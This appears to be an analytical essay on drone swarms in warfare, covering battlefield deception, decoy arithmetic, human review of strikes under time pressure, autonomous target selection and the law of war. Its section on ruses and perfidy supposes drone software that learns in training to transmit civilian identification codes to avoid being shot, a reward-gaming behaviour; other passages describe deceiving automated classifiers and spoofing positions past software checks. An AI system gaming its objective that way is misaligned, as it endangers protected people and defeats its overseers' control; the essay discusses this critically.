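Every drone's behaviour has to fit the same story for as long as the deception lasts. Before a real crossing, an army would scout the far bank, bring up bridging equipment and perhaps jam the defenders' radios just before the assault, so drones that jammed first and scouted afterwards would look odd. Behaviour that is normally sensible can also give the deception away. A drone with a low battery would normally fly to the nearest launch site, but if that site is in the south, near the real crossing, the drone may lead the enemy there. A single mistake can reveal that the other drones' actions were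 also part of a deception, which makes errors more serious than in a search, where one usually leaves only a gap.

The story can also mislead friendly forces. A neighbouring unit might send help to the false crossing, or friendly drones might report the decoys as real vehicles. Telling everybody would prevent this but make a leak more likely. Olds's planners kept other American aircraft out of the area and did not brief the pilots until 30 December. With a swarm, secrecy conflicts with mission command, because a drone needs more than its own part of the plan to adjust that part sensibly when the situation changes. If a drone carrying the whole plan crashes on the wrong side of the river, the enemy may learn the plan.

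Finally, a swarm can observe only what enemy forces do, not what their commander believes. The software could have a measurable goal, such as continuing the deception until 04:00 unless the northern reserves start to move south. But the reserves might stay in the north out of habit, or because the enemy has seen through the story and wants to hide that. The result was unusually clear at the trench at Pokrovsk, where one call produced one visible reaction within two minutes. In less clear cases, people probably have to write the story and judge whether it is working, while the swarm maintains the individual signs that support it.

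### The U.S. Army's plans

American doctrine gives control of deception to fairly senior commands. Turner Shaw's article *Train to Lie* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes doctrinal deception as aimed mainly at misleading the enemy's commander and intelligence staff. A theatre command controls the largest deceptions, and a brigade is the lowest level that controls tactical ones. In one Pacific exercise, Shaw's brigade set up a task force that imitated its command post with physical decoys and radio transmitters.

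Shaw wants deception doctrine to cover smaller units too. This would suit cheap drones, but if each platoon invents its own cover story, the stories may contradict one another. Maurin therefore proposes one coherent system for deception, from the smallest units up to a corps.

The Army's field manual also requires commanders to get approval before they use deception to keep their own operations secret, according to Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*. A swarm that changes its false signs every few minutes could not wait for approval each time, so someone would have to approve a range of deception stories in advance.

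Trevithick (2026) reported in October, in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, that deception was emerging as a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations. A concept of operations sets out what the Army wants to do and is not evidence that drones can do it yet.

CSIS's *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* puts more weight on organisation and calls for permanent deception units. Its examples include Operation Viersen, which concealed where the US Ninth Army would cross the Rhine, and Task Force Troy, which used decoys and broadcasts to hold Iraqi attention on a front that would normally need a division. The article attributes such successes to dedicated units with the right skills and authority rather than to exceptional technology. This seems plausible for swarms too, because false signs are easier to produce than to keep consistent.

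### Russian decoys in Ukraine

Russia uses a simpler kind of deception. Since 2024 it has sent cheap Gerbera and Parodiya decoy drones alongside its Shahed attack drones, whose Russian-made versions are called Geran. The basic Geran follows a preprogrammed route, so most of these drones probably don't form a swarm in the strict sense.

The decoys carry a lens that makes them look much like a Shahed on radar. Ukrinform's *AP: Russians start using thermobaric drones alongside decoys*, which summarises an older Associated Press report, explains that Ukraine could not risk letting any drone through because radar could not show which ones were armed. Some decoys also carry cameras that locate air defences, so firing at a decoy may reveal the gun's position. A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman warned in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* that other decoys can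 carry explosives. Defenders therefore can't always ignore a drone they recognise as a decoy.

Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that Russia has also put mock air-to-air missiles on some Shahed attack drones to intimidate Ukrainian pilots and draw interceptors. The fakes are more believable because a Shahed with a real missile appeared in late 2025.

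Decoys have recently made up 30–40% of the drones Russia launches. Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) puts the share at about 40% for the last three months of 2025, with more in mass attacks and as little as 20% in small, targeted ones. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) counts 6,583 launches in April 2026, of which 4,335 were strike drones, so about 34% were decoys. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) gives 30–40% for May.

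The share of decoys may rise. Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*, so decoys would make up 45% of the total. Russia still used both decoy types in a 433-drone attack on the night before 1 November, according to NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026).

### The arithmetic of decoys

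Suppose a radar shows 100 tracks, 70 of them decoys and 30 attackers, which is a higher share of decoys than Russia uses. The defender has 40 interceptors that never miss, and fires each at a different track. If the defender can't tell the tracks apart, each attacker has a 40% chance of being hit, so the defender stops 30 × 0.4 = 12 attackers on average, and usually between 8 and 16. In the average case, the other 28 interceptors hit decoys and 18 attackers get through.

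Frontliner gives a price of $2,000–3,000 for a Gerbera and $50,000–70,000 for a Shahed, so 70 decoys cost about as much as three attack drones. If the attacker had bought three more attack drones instead, the defender would have faced 33 tracks with 40 interceptors and stopped them all.

Now suppose that the defender's software labels each track as an attacker or a decoy, and the defender fires at the supposed attackers first:

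| Attackers labelled correctly | Decoys labelled as attackers | Attackers stopped | Attackers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | No labels | 12 | 18 |
| 60% | 40% | 16 | 14 |
| 70% | 30% | 20 | 10 |
| 80% | 20% | 24 | 6 |
| 90% | 10% | 27 | 3 |
| 100% | 0% | 30 | 0 |

With 80% accuracy, the software correctly labels 24 of the 30 attackers and wrongly labels 14 of the 70 decoys as attackers. The defender fires at these 38 tracks and has two interceptors left, which will probably hit decoys. Without labels, the defender would need about 80 interceptors to stop 24 attackers, so the software helps as much as doubling the supply.

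Firing sooner doesn't help, because an interceptor fired at a random track has a 30% chance of hitting an attacker whether it is fired in the first minute or the tenth. It can do harm if the labels would improve with more observation. Suppose their accuracy is 60% at first and 80% a few minutes later. Firing at once would stop about 16 attackers, while waiting would stop about 24. Even if a third of the tracks could no longer be intercepted after the wait, the defender would still stop about 17.

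Speed would help if the defender were short of time rather than interceptors, for example if the tracks would reach their targets before it could launch all 40 interceptors. Faster labelling would also help, because the defender could then choose its shots well without waiting.

Imperfect decoys can still be useful. The Modern War Institute argues that even against an advanced enemy, cheap decoys add to the difficulties that jamming and limited processing power already cause. In the table, decoys that cut the software's accuracy from 90% to 70% let seven more attackers through.

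### Effects on Ukraine's defences

It is hard to measure how much the decoys have helped Russia. Anokhin calculates that 17% of all drones launched in December 2025 scored hits, or 29% of the attack drones. In some attacks with 100–200 drones, 40–50% of all those launched scored hits, but the rate was usually lower in mass attacks. On the night of 5–6 December, Russia launched 653 drones, apparently more than half of them decoys, and 60 (9%) hit something.

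This doesn't necessarily mean that decoys don't work, because the mass attacks usually accompanied missiles. Anokhin thinks the drones' more important task was to exhaust the air defences so that the missiles could get through, and a drone hit rate doesn't measure whether they did. Many of the more successful attacks were also on places near the front or the border, where flight times are shorter. The hit rates are rough, because hits and interceptions add up exactly to launches in every month, with no separate count of drones that crashed or got lost.

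Cheaper interceptors have weakened the economic argument for decoys. A Western surface-to-air missile costs at least several hundred thousand dollars, but Maurin puts Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone at $2,500, about the price of a Gerbera decoy. Even so, a decoy still uses up an interceptor and its crew's time.

Most of the drones that now get through are fast. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and that the gap between launches and interceptions began to widen in June. In one week of November, Ukraine stopped 77% of the jet-powered Shaheds and 91% of the other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). About 255 jets got past the defences, compared with roughly 70 other drones. A slow foam decoy can't pass for a jet, just as the Phantoms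 could not have passed for bombers at the wrong speed. Unless Russia builds faster decoys, the defenders can identify the jets by their speed, but they still have to catch them.

### Deceiving the swarm and its commander

An enemy can use the same methods against a swarm, the oldest being false targets. A swarm can look at a suspicious truck from several sides, but if all its drones run the same recognition software, they may all make the same mistake, so ten matching reports may be no better evidence than one. A different kind of sensor would be a better check, because a plywood truck that looks real on camera may not give off the heat of a real one.

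An enemy can also send false satellite signals ("spoofing"), which make a drone miscalculate its position. *From Shahed to Geran* (CSIS, 2026) cites a Ukrainian Air Force official's claim that electronic warfare, including jamming and spoofing, can neutralise nearly half of the Geran drones in some night attacks. Russia has responded with antennas that filter out interference from several directions.

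False positions are a particular problem for command because many of the limits on a drone are boundaries on a map. A drone with a false position can leave its authorised area and still pass a software check that relies on that position. Drones that measure their distances to each other can sometimes detect the error, because their calculated positions may not match those distances.

Maurin argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, as well as the enemy commander. He acknowledges that this is a proposal, since he saw people react to his fake call but not software. He also has a commercial interest, because he founded a company that makes decoys. An unfamiliar fake may work the first time, but software trained on confirmed examples will recognise it later. Even then, checking and rejecting it may take up an analyst's time. Deception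 is more dangerous if an enemy can predict how the software will respond.

Misleading the commander can do the most damage, because the commander directs all the drones. Defense One describes self-deception as one of the most effective ways to deceive people, and quotes the Army historian Conrad Crane: "It is easier to deceive us than most of our enemies." A commander who expects an attack in the north will send most of the drones there, receive most of the reports from there, and take those reports as confirmation. Keeping a few drones in the south helps guard against this and takes little from the main effort. The commander can also look for evidence that a faked operation would lack. If there is heavy radio traffic near a supposed river crossing but the drones have found no bridging equipment after several hours, the traffic may be fake.

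### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war permits most deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, allows ruses of war such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law requires protection for someone, with the intent to betray that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military manual also prohibits killing or wounding by perfidy.

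The size of a lie doesn't determine whether it is a ruse or perfidy. A Gerbera that poses as a Shahed is a ruse, because it leads the defenders to think they should shoot. An armed drone that poses as a medical aircraft so that the defenders hold their fire, and then bombs them, does what would be perfidy if a pilot did it. Maurin's call for help was a ruse, but it would have been perfidy if he had offered to surrender and then shot the soldiers who came to accept.

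Article 37 doesn't cover a drone that poses as a civilian aircraft only to take photographs, because the drone doesn't kill, injure or capture anyone. But if the drone displays a red cross, it breaks Article 38, even if no one is hurt.

A commander who orders a drone to send a false medical signal before an attack is clearly responsible for it. Responsibility is much less clear if the software learned the deception by itself. For example, a company might train drones in a simulator and reward them for reaching their targets. If the simulated gunners don't fire at aircraft with a civilian identification code, the software may learn to transmit one. Perfidy requires an intent to betray, which the software presumably doesn't have, and the commander may not have known about the behaviour.

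The state would still be responsible for what its armed forces did. It would be hard to excuse a commander who had seen the behaviour in a test and launched the drones anyway, or a developer who noticed it and kept quiet. If nobody noticed, it may be impossible to find any individual guilty of perfidy. Article 86 of the protocol makes superiors responsible for failing to prevent breaches they had reason to expect from their subordinates, but its drafters had human subordinates in mind.

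Preventing the problem is easier than assigning blame afterwards. A fixed check outside the learned software could stop a swarm from using civilian codes, medical signals and other protected signs, even if the software selects them. It would be much less reliable at recognising a manoeuvre that people on the ground might mistake for a surrender or a rescue.

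## Human approval of force under time pressure

A fixed rule can stop a swarm from sending a false medical signal, but it can't determine whether a particular truck is a legitimate target. That takes judgement, which a person can exercise before each attack, while the swarm is attacking, or hours earlier when setting its limits. In each case, the person may have too little time or information for their approval to affect what the swarm does.

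### What an approval needs

Suppose a drone films a truck under trees near a village, and its software proposes an attack, which a captain at a screen can approve or refuse. She needs the authority to decide, so that the software cannot attack if she refuses. She needs information, such as how old the picture is and who else is near the truck. She also needs to understand what she is looking at. A confidence score of 0.9 may mislead her if she doesn't know that the software often confuses farm trucks with army ones in snow.

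An operator who must approve an attack needs enough time to think and a real option to refuse. Refusing is easy if the attack can't go ahead until she approves it, but harder if her colonel keeps asking why her shift approves fewer attacks than the others.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, gives an example from cloud computing of people approving work they did not understand. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems. Because the Pentagon restricted foreigners' access, the company hired "digital escorts" in the United States to make the engineers' changes. The escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and often did not understand the changes, so they had little way to tell when to refuse.

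The article also argues that reviewers lose much of their purpose unless they repeat the software's work, which would remove much of the reason for using the software. This is too strong for many swarm tasks, because checking a target often takes far less effort than finding it. Ten drones may search for an hour to find a truck that a person can recognise in one good picture. *Using drone swarms with manoeuvre units*, from the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, describes this division of work. No operator can watch every drone's video continuously, but an operator will probably have to confirm or reject detections, partly because a hot spot in the terrain may register as a person or a vehicle.

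The dilemma is much more serious when a proposal to use force rests on thousands of phone records and movements, because nobody can check it without going through much of the same material.

The three forms of control meet the conditions to different degrees:

| | Approval of each attack | Supervision with a veto | Advance authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer decides on one attack | The supervisor can stop an attack | The commander decides on a class of attacks |
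| Information | A recent picture of the target | A recent picture, if the supervisor is watching that drone | Nothing about the particular target |
| Understanding | How the software recognises targets | The same, and what the swarm will do next | How the swarm will behave in situations that haven't arisen yet |
| Time | Short when proposals queue | Limited by the speed of the attack | Ample before launch |
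| Option to refuse | Doing nothing prevents the attack | Doing nothing allows the attack | Full before launch, but dependent on a radio link afterwards |

### The arithmetic of review

Sixty drones that each propose one action every ten minutes produce six proposals a minute. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each handles three a minute. Two reviewers can barely keep up, and only if they never pause and the proposals arrive at even intervals.

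In practice, proposals would arrive in bunches. If twelve drones find the same convoy and each proposes an attack, two reviewers need two minutes to assess the proposals, and another twelve arrive in the meantime. The reviewers have no spare capacity, so they never clear the backlog.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an idea of the delays. The figures below assume that proposals arrive at random and that review times vary around an average of 20 seconds, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution):

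| Reviewers | Proposals per minute | Share of time busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 | 90% | 85 seconds |
| 2 | 6 | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 3 | 6 | 67% | 9 seconds |
| 4 | 6 | 50% | 2 seconds |

The first row is the case with six of the sixty drones removed, and it shows that even a team with a little slack can build up long delays. With three reviewers, each is idle a third of the time. Reviewers need that time to catch up when requests arrive in bunches, and it keeps their workload just below the 70% level above which operators tend to perform worse. A commander short of staff may still be tempted to fill it with other work.

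If the commander can't spare three reviewers, something else has to change. One reviewer who is busy two-thirds of the time has 40 seconds of review time in every minute, which leaves these choices:

| Choice | What it means for sixty drones | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Three on duty, or nine people in eight-hour shifts | Staff, and the risk that two reviewers approve attacks on the same truck |
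| Fewer proposals | One reviewer sees two a minute, and the software drops the other four | Nobody knows what the software dropped |
| Shorter review | One reviewer sees all six, for less than 7 seconds each | Little time to look at anything except the target |
| Wider advance authorisation | One reviewer sees two a minute, and four go ahead under a general permission | 240 actions an hour without individual approval |

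Dropping proposals is usually the safest of these options when the swarm is attacking, because wrongly approving a proposal may kill someone, while wrongly dropping one means a missed opportunity. In air defence the reverse can be true, since a dropped proposal may have been to shoot down an incoming missile. Software can also merge duplicates, so that twelve reports of one convoy become a single proposal.

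The commander can also sort the proposals by their consequences. The Cipher Brief argues that rules should distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones. A drone that flies closer for a better look can usually fly back. If only one proposal in six involves force, a single reviewer who handles only those can spend 40 seconds on each and be busy two-thirds of the time. This doubles the review time with a third of the staff. But someone first has to decide which actions are harmless, and flying closer may not be if it reveals the swarm.

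### A veto with a deadline

People need as long to judge an action they might veto as one they might approve, so supervision with a veto doesn't avoid the queue, even though nobody has to approve anything. If supervisors run out of time to decide on a veto, the action goes ahead, whereas it would not if it needed their approval.

Suppose the sixty drones act unless a supervisor objects within 30 seconds, as in one version of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. If three reviewers work through every proposal in turn, about 37% of reviews will still be unfinished after 30 seconds. Roughly 130 actions an hour would therefore go ahead before review was complete, whereas under individual approval they would wait. More uniform review times would reduce that number, but having only two reviewers would make it much higher.

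The supervisor also has to notice that something is wrong, and the operators in that experiment overlooked some problems for minutes. A countdown on a screen attracts more attention than a circling drone, but a veto still works best when the supervisor has few machines to watch and knows what an error would look like.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, use the term interchangeably with automation complacency, but distinguishing the two can help. Complacency, in the sense of no longer watching closely, is most harmful in supervisors with a veto, because they have to notice errors unprompted. Automation bias affects even a reviewer who is looking directly at the proposal.

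According to Cowen and Williams, people become complacent through monotony, fatigue, boredom and long periods of stable operation with few critical decisions. Reliable software creates these conditions. Each of the three reviewers in the example sees 120 proposals an hour. If one in 20 is wrong, a reviewer sees six errors an hour and has good reason to stay suspicious. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer sees about one error among the 960 proposals in an eight-hour shift.

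Suppose that the suspicious reviewers catch 80% of errors and the complacent ones only 10% (invented figures). The swarm then takes this many wrong actions:

| Software's error rate | Errors that reviewers catch | Wrong actions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 80% | 3.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.3 |
| 1 in 20, after a long period at 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 16 |

Results are much better in the second row than in the first even though the reviewers do almost nothing, so complacency alone is not a reason to prefer worse software. The situation in the third row is dangerous because an enemy can raise the error rate overnight with a new decoy, and reviewers who have seen hardly any errors for months may be slow to react.

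Cowen and Williams recommend "management by consent", in which the system needs a person's active agreement, over "management by exception", in which the person only steps in when something seems wrong. They exclude situations with almost no time to respond. They also want displays to show the steps behind a recommendation and make the user criticise it or consider alternatives, though a reviewer with 20 seconds has little time to do so. They recommend regular practice with simulated critical events as well. These recommendations seem sensible, but the article proposes experiments and reports no results. Cowen and Williams also work for Monterey Technologies, which specialises in how people and systems work together.

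A commander could measure how often reviewers miss false proposals by planting known ones in the queue, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage X-rays, and blocking the swarm from acting on them. A reliable estimate requires many such tests, because a reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors could still be missing up to about 14% of them in the long run, at the 95% confidence level.

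### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies the objects on its radar. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, so the soldiers operating it believed it was heading for them. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

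The Tornado case complicates any simple rule about human control. The soldiers had authority but very little time, and their main evidence about the track was the software's classification. Waiting would have been the right choice only because the software was wrong. If the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. Information from a separate source, such as word that a British aircraft was returning, would probably have helped them more than a few extra seconds with the same display.

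### Lavender

The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Lavender, an Israeli system, generated lists of people in Gaza as possible targets. According to their reports, it produced proposals faster than people could examine them, the same problem that arises with drone swarms, although Lavender did not control one. They reported that some human reviews took about 20 seconds. The Cipher Brief, which relies on their reporting, says junior operators were under extreme pressure to strike at a high pace and could not meaningfully verify the lists at that speed.

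The Israeli military disputes this. It has denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources. It says analysts have to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't check what happened in individual reviews.

If the reports are right, several conditions failed together. Twenty seconds may be enough to recognise a tank in a picture, but not to judge whether months of intelligence show that a man is a fighter. The pressure to strike quickly would also have made it harder to refuse. The Cipher Brief calls such reviews the worst of both options, because they slow the system down without making it safer. It concludes that a force should either slow the system or narrow its task until people can review it properly, or else admit that the system is effectively autonomous and design the controls to match. On this view,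 responsibility also shifts towards the developers, the testers and the commanders who set the limits. That is fair but incomplete, because a commander who sets an impossible pace is also responsible for that pace.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an air strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed many children, though counts of the dead differ. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) gives 123 schoolchildren. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US air strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

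An investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members who had taken part. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the US military delayed a related intelligence review. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October.

Public knowledge of the causes therefore comes mostly from unnamed officials. In September, US media reported that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of those reports, the US military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier, but by 2018 commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military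 intelligence database.

Officials also told reporters that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing targets. These staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. IBTimes UK adds that the military had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. According to its headline, the Pentagon blamed the AI system, but the article's summary describes reliance on the system as one of several contributing factors.

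Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. The US government had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike by 20 September, although some people at the Pentagon reportedly knew within hours that the US was responsible. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but his belief doesn't establish that, and the presence of a human wouldn't show that the approval meant much.

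If the press accounts are accurate, the staff were relying on a check that nobody had built. This is an unusual form of automation bias, because they seem to have trusted the absence of a warning. Studying the same record for longer would not have revealed the school, but a recent picture probably would have.

Time pressure may still have contributed. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a pace that makes it hard to obtain and study recent images of each one unless planners have done so beforehand. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the humans may have been unable to keep up.

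Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the school strike, although it did not involve a swarm. A drone over the site might have filmed the football pitch, but that would have helped only if the software or a person watching the video had treated the pitch as a reason to stop.

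### A drone that chose its own target

Advance authorisation lets people make the decision before they are under time pressure. In January 2026, a small drone flying over a Swedish test range detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the test, identifies the drone as BAE Systems' ALMA and its software developer as Scaleout. The drone relied on the human-drawn map that Amir reported. People also defined the mission and its limits, and one of them pressed a button to start it, but nobody approved the attack on that particular vehicle.

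A pilot stood by with a working radio link throughout the test but never stepped in. The test therefore combined advance authorisation with supervision. Conditions were easy, since the pilot had only one drone to watch, on a military range. The software found and hit a target without help, but one successful strike can't show how often it would choose the wrong target or how it would behave among civilians.

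Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a similar demonstration in Sweden, with no operator in the loop while the drone pursued its target. It names a different drone and different targets (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle), so this may have been a separate flight. The software scores everything the drone has detected, using criteria that people can set for the mission, and the drone pursues the object with the highest score. If something more valuable comes into view, the drone can switch to it without human approval. If it loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and looks again.

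Someone who authorises such a mission approves a ranking and an area without knowing what the drone will find there. A ranking always puts some candidate first, even if every candidate is poor, so the authorisation also needs a minimum standard that a target must meet before the drone can attack it. The risk of error also depends on the type of target. An armoured engineering vehicle can look much like a bulldozer, and civilian bulldozers may be clearing rubble nearby after a bombardment.

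Some types of target are easier to define. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose location was unknown at launch, as InternetUA notes. Few civilian objects transmit like an air defence radar, so the software is less likely to confuse the two. But the signal alone does not show who is standing next to the radar.

### Artillery, mines and changing scenes

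Besides Harpy, there are precedents in artillery, mines and guided bombs. Artillery officers have long approved fire on places the gunners cannot see, and nobody can call back a shell. A mine goes off when something triggers it, perhaps years after the people who laid it have left. The Cipher Brief describes a gradual shift from laser-guided bombs, which still needed someone to mark the target, to GPS-guided ones, which need only coordinates.

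Compared with a shell or a mine, a drone that is allowed to attack only one type of vehicle, within a set area and for a limited time, seems fairly restrained. Unlike them, it can also look again just before it strikes and turn away.

The comparison with mines is not entirely reassuring, though, because their harm to civilians long after the fighting is one of the main objections to them. The comparison with artillery is closer, but a shell usually lands soon after the decision to fire. A drone may search for hours, and the scene can change in that time. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter an authorised area at random, on average once every two hours, and that there were none when the commander gave approval:

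| Weapon | Time since approval | Chance that a civilian vehicle has entered |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | 1 minute | 1% |
| Drone flying to a known target | 20 minutes | 15% |
| Drone patrolling the area | 2 hours | 63% |
| Drone patrolling the area | 6 hours | 95% |

A vehicle that enters the area won't necessarily be attacked. If the drone's software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 50 for a target, the chance of at least one such mistake during the six-hour permission is about 6%. A commander might accept that risk on an empty steppe with a brigade in danger, but not on a road that refugees use. The risk depends on the software, the traffic and the length of the permission, and the commander can estimate the last two before launch.

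An approval can also become void while the swarm is still within its limits. In Just Security's example, a brigade approved an attack on a tank formation, and the tanks scattered before the drones arrived. If the commander approved the attack because the formation threatened a bridge, and the crews have since abandoned their vehicles, the reason for the attack no longer exists, even if the targets are still tanks, inside the boundary and within the permitted time.

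One remedy is to write the reason into the authorisation as a condition that the drone checks before it strikes, for example that the tanks are still moving towards the bridge. This works only for facts that the drone's sensors can detect. A drone can detect that a tank has stopped beside a barn, but probably not that a family is sheltering inside the barn. If the approval depended on the barn being empty, someone has to check the barn again before the attack.

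## Rules on human control of autonomous weapons

Rechecking a target before a strike is a legal duty as well as good practice. The law of war bound commanders long before drone swarms existed, and some governments have added their own policies on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, governments agreed to start drafting international rules. Most of these rules and proposals call for some human role, but they differ on whether that role applies to each strike, each type of weapon or the whole mission.

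### What the law of war requires

Additional Protocol I sets out the main duties. Distinction means that commanders may attack only fighters and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify a target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack once it becomes clear that the attack would be unlawful. The United States is not a party to the protocol but accepts the core of these duties.

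Suppose a commander sends 12 armed drones into a river valley from 03:00 to 07:00 to destroy the enemy's bridging vehicles, without approving each attack. That one order may lead to a dozen attacks, and nobody knows beforehand exactly where or when they will happen. The commander therefore cannot consider the place and time of each attack, as an officer can when ordering one gun to fire once.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, states that before ordering the use of an autonomous weapon, a commander must assess whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The assessment must cover any change in circumstances that the commander could reasonably foresee.

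By that standard, every attack the order permits must be lawful, not just most of them. An attack may be lawful in an empty field at 03:30 but not in a village street at 06:30, when people are leaving for work. An order that permits both is too broad, even if most of the vehicles are in the fields. The commander can exclude the village from the permitted area or end the permission at 05:30.

Distinction is easiest for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and purpose-built bridging vehicles, and harder for objects that are military only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Software that matches shapes can't detect the change. Distinction is harder still for people, because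 a soldier becomes protected the moment he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight.

Proportionality is hard to judge because the benefit of each strike depends on the earlier ones. If the enemy has ten bridging vehicles and needs six to span the river, it can't cross after losing five. Destroying a sixth endangers bystanders as much as destroying the first did, but gains much less. The swarm needs a rule to stop at five, and the drones have to transmit their hits to one another, which they can't do under radio silence.

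When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that it would judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not of isolated parts of it. On that reading, a commander can weigh the first five strikes together. But the protocol also forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single target, so a commander can't count strikes as one attack merely because they fall within the same town.

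The duty to take precautions continues after launch. If a drone films children beside a vehicle, anyone who sees the footage and can stop the attack must do so. If the communications link is down, nobody sees the footage, and the commander may not be at fault for failing to cancel because the law requires only feasible precautions. But the duty also covers the commander's earlier choice of a weapon that might be impossible to recall. Programming the drones to hold fire when they detect people nearby would help, as would authorizing attacks for a shorter period.

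Governments may dispute the ICRC paper's interpretation of the law. A literal guarantee about every possible strike would rule out any software with a known error rate. The standard is more practical because it covers only reasonably foreseeable changes, but it does not specify how unlikely a mistake must be before a commander may accept the risk.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

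The Pentagon's directive allows a person to exercise judgment when planning the mission or setting the drones' limits, so it doesn't require a human in the loop. It also provides a way to approve weapons that then choose their own targets. It doesn't define "appropriate" human judgment. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, noted that the phrase had not changed from the previous version and was central to the US position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify it.

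A fair argument for flexibility is that a crew with seconds to stop a missile can't deliberate as long as a commander planning an attack near a village. But flexibility also leaves outsiders with no clear way to show that someone used too little judgment.

A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further input from an operator, so a drone without a radio link must stop.

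Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The first reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Both times, the reviewers check the plans for human judgment, the legal review and the tests, which must include realistic enemy countermeasures. In the second review, they also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

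An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. An update that lets approved drones share targets could require a new review, but someone has to decide whether the change is substantial.

Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

| Exemption | What it could mean for a swarm |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | An operator picks out a tank column, and the drones decide which of them fires first |
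| Supervised defence of bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks | Interceptors destroy drones that are attacking a base |
| Supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles | Armed drones protect reconnaissance drones from interceptors |
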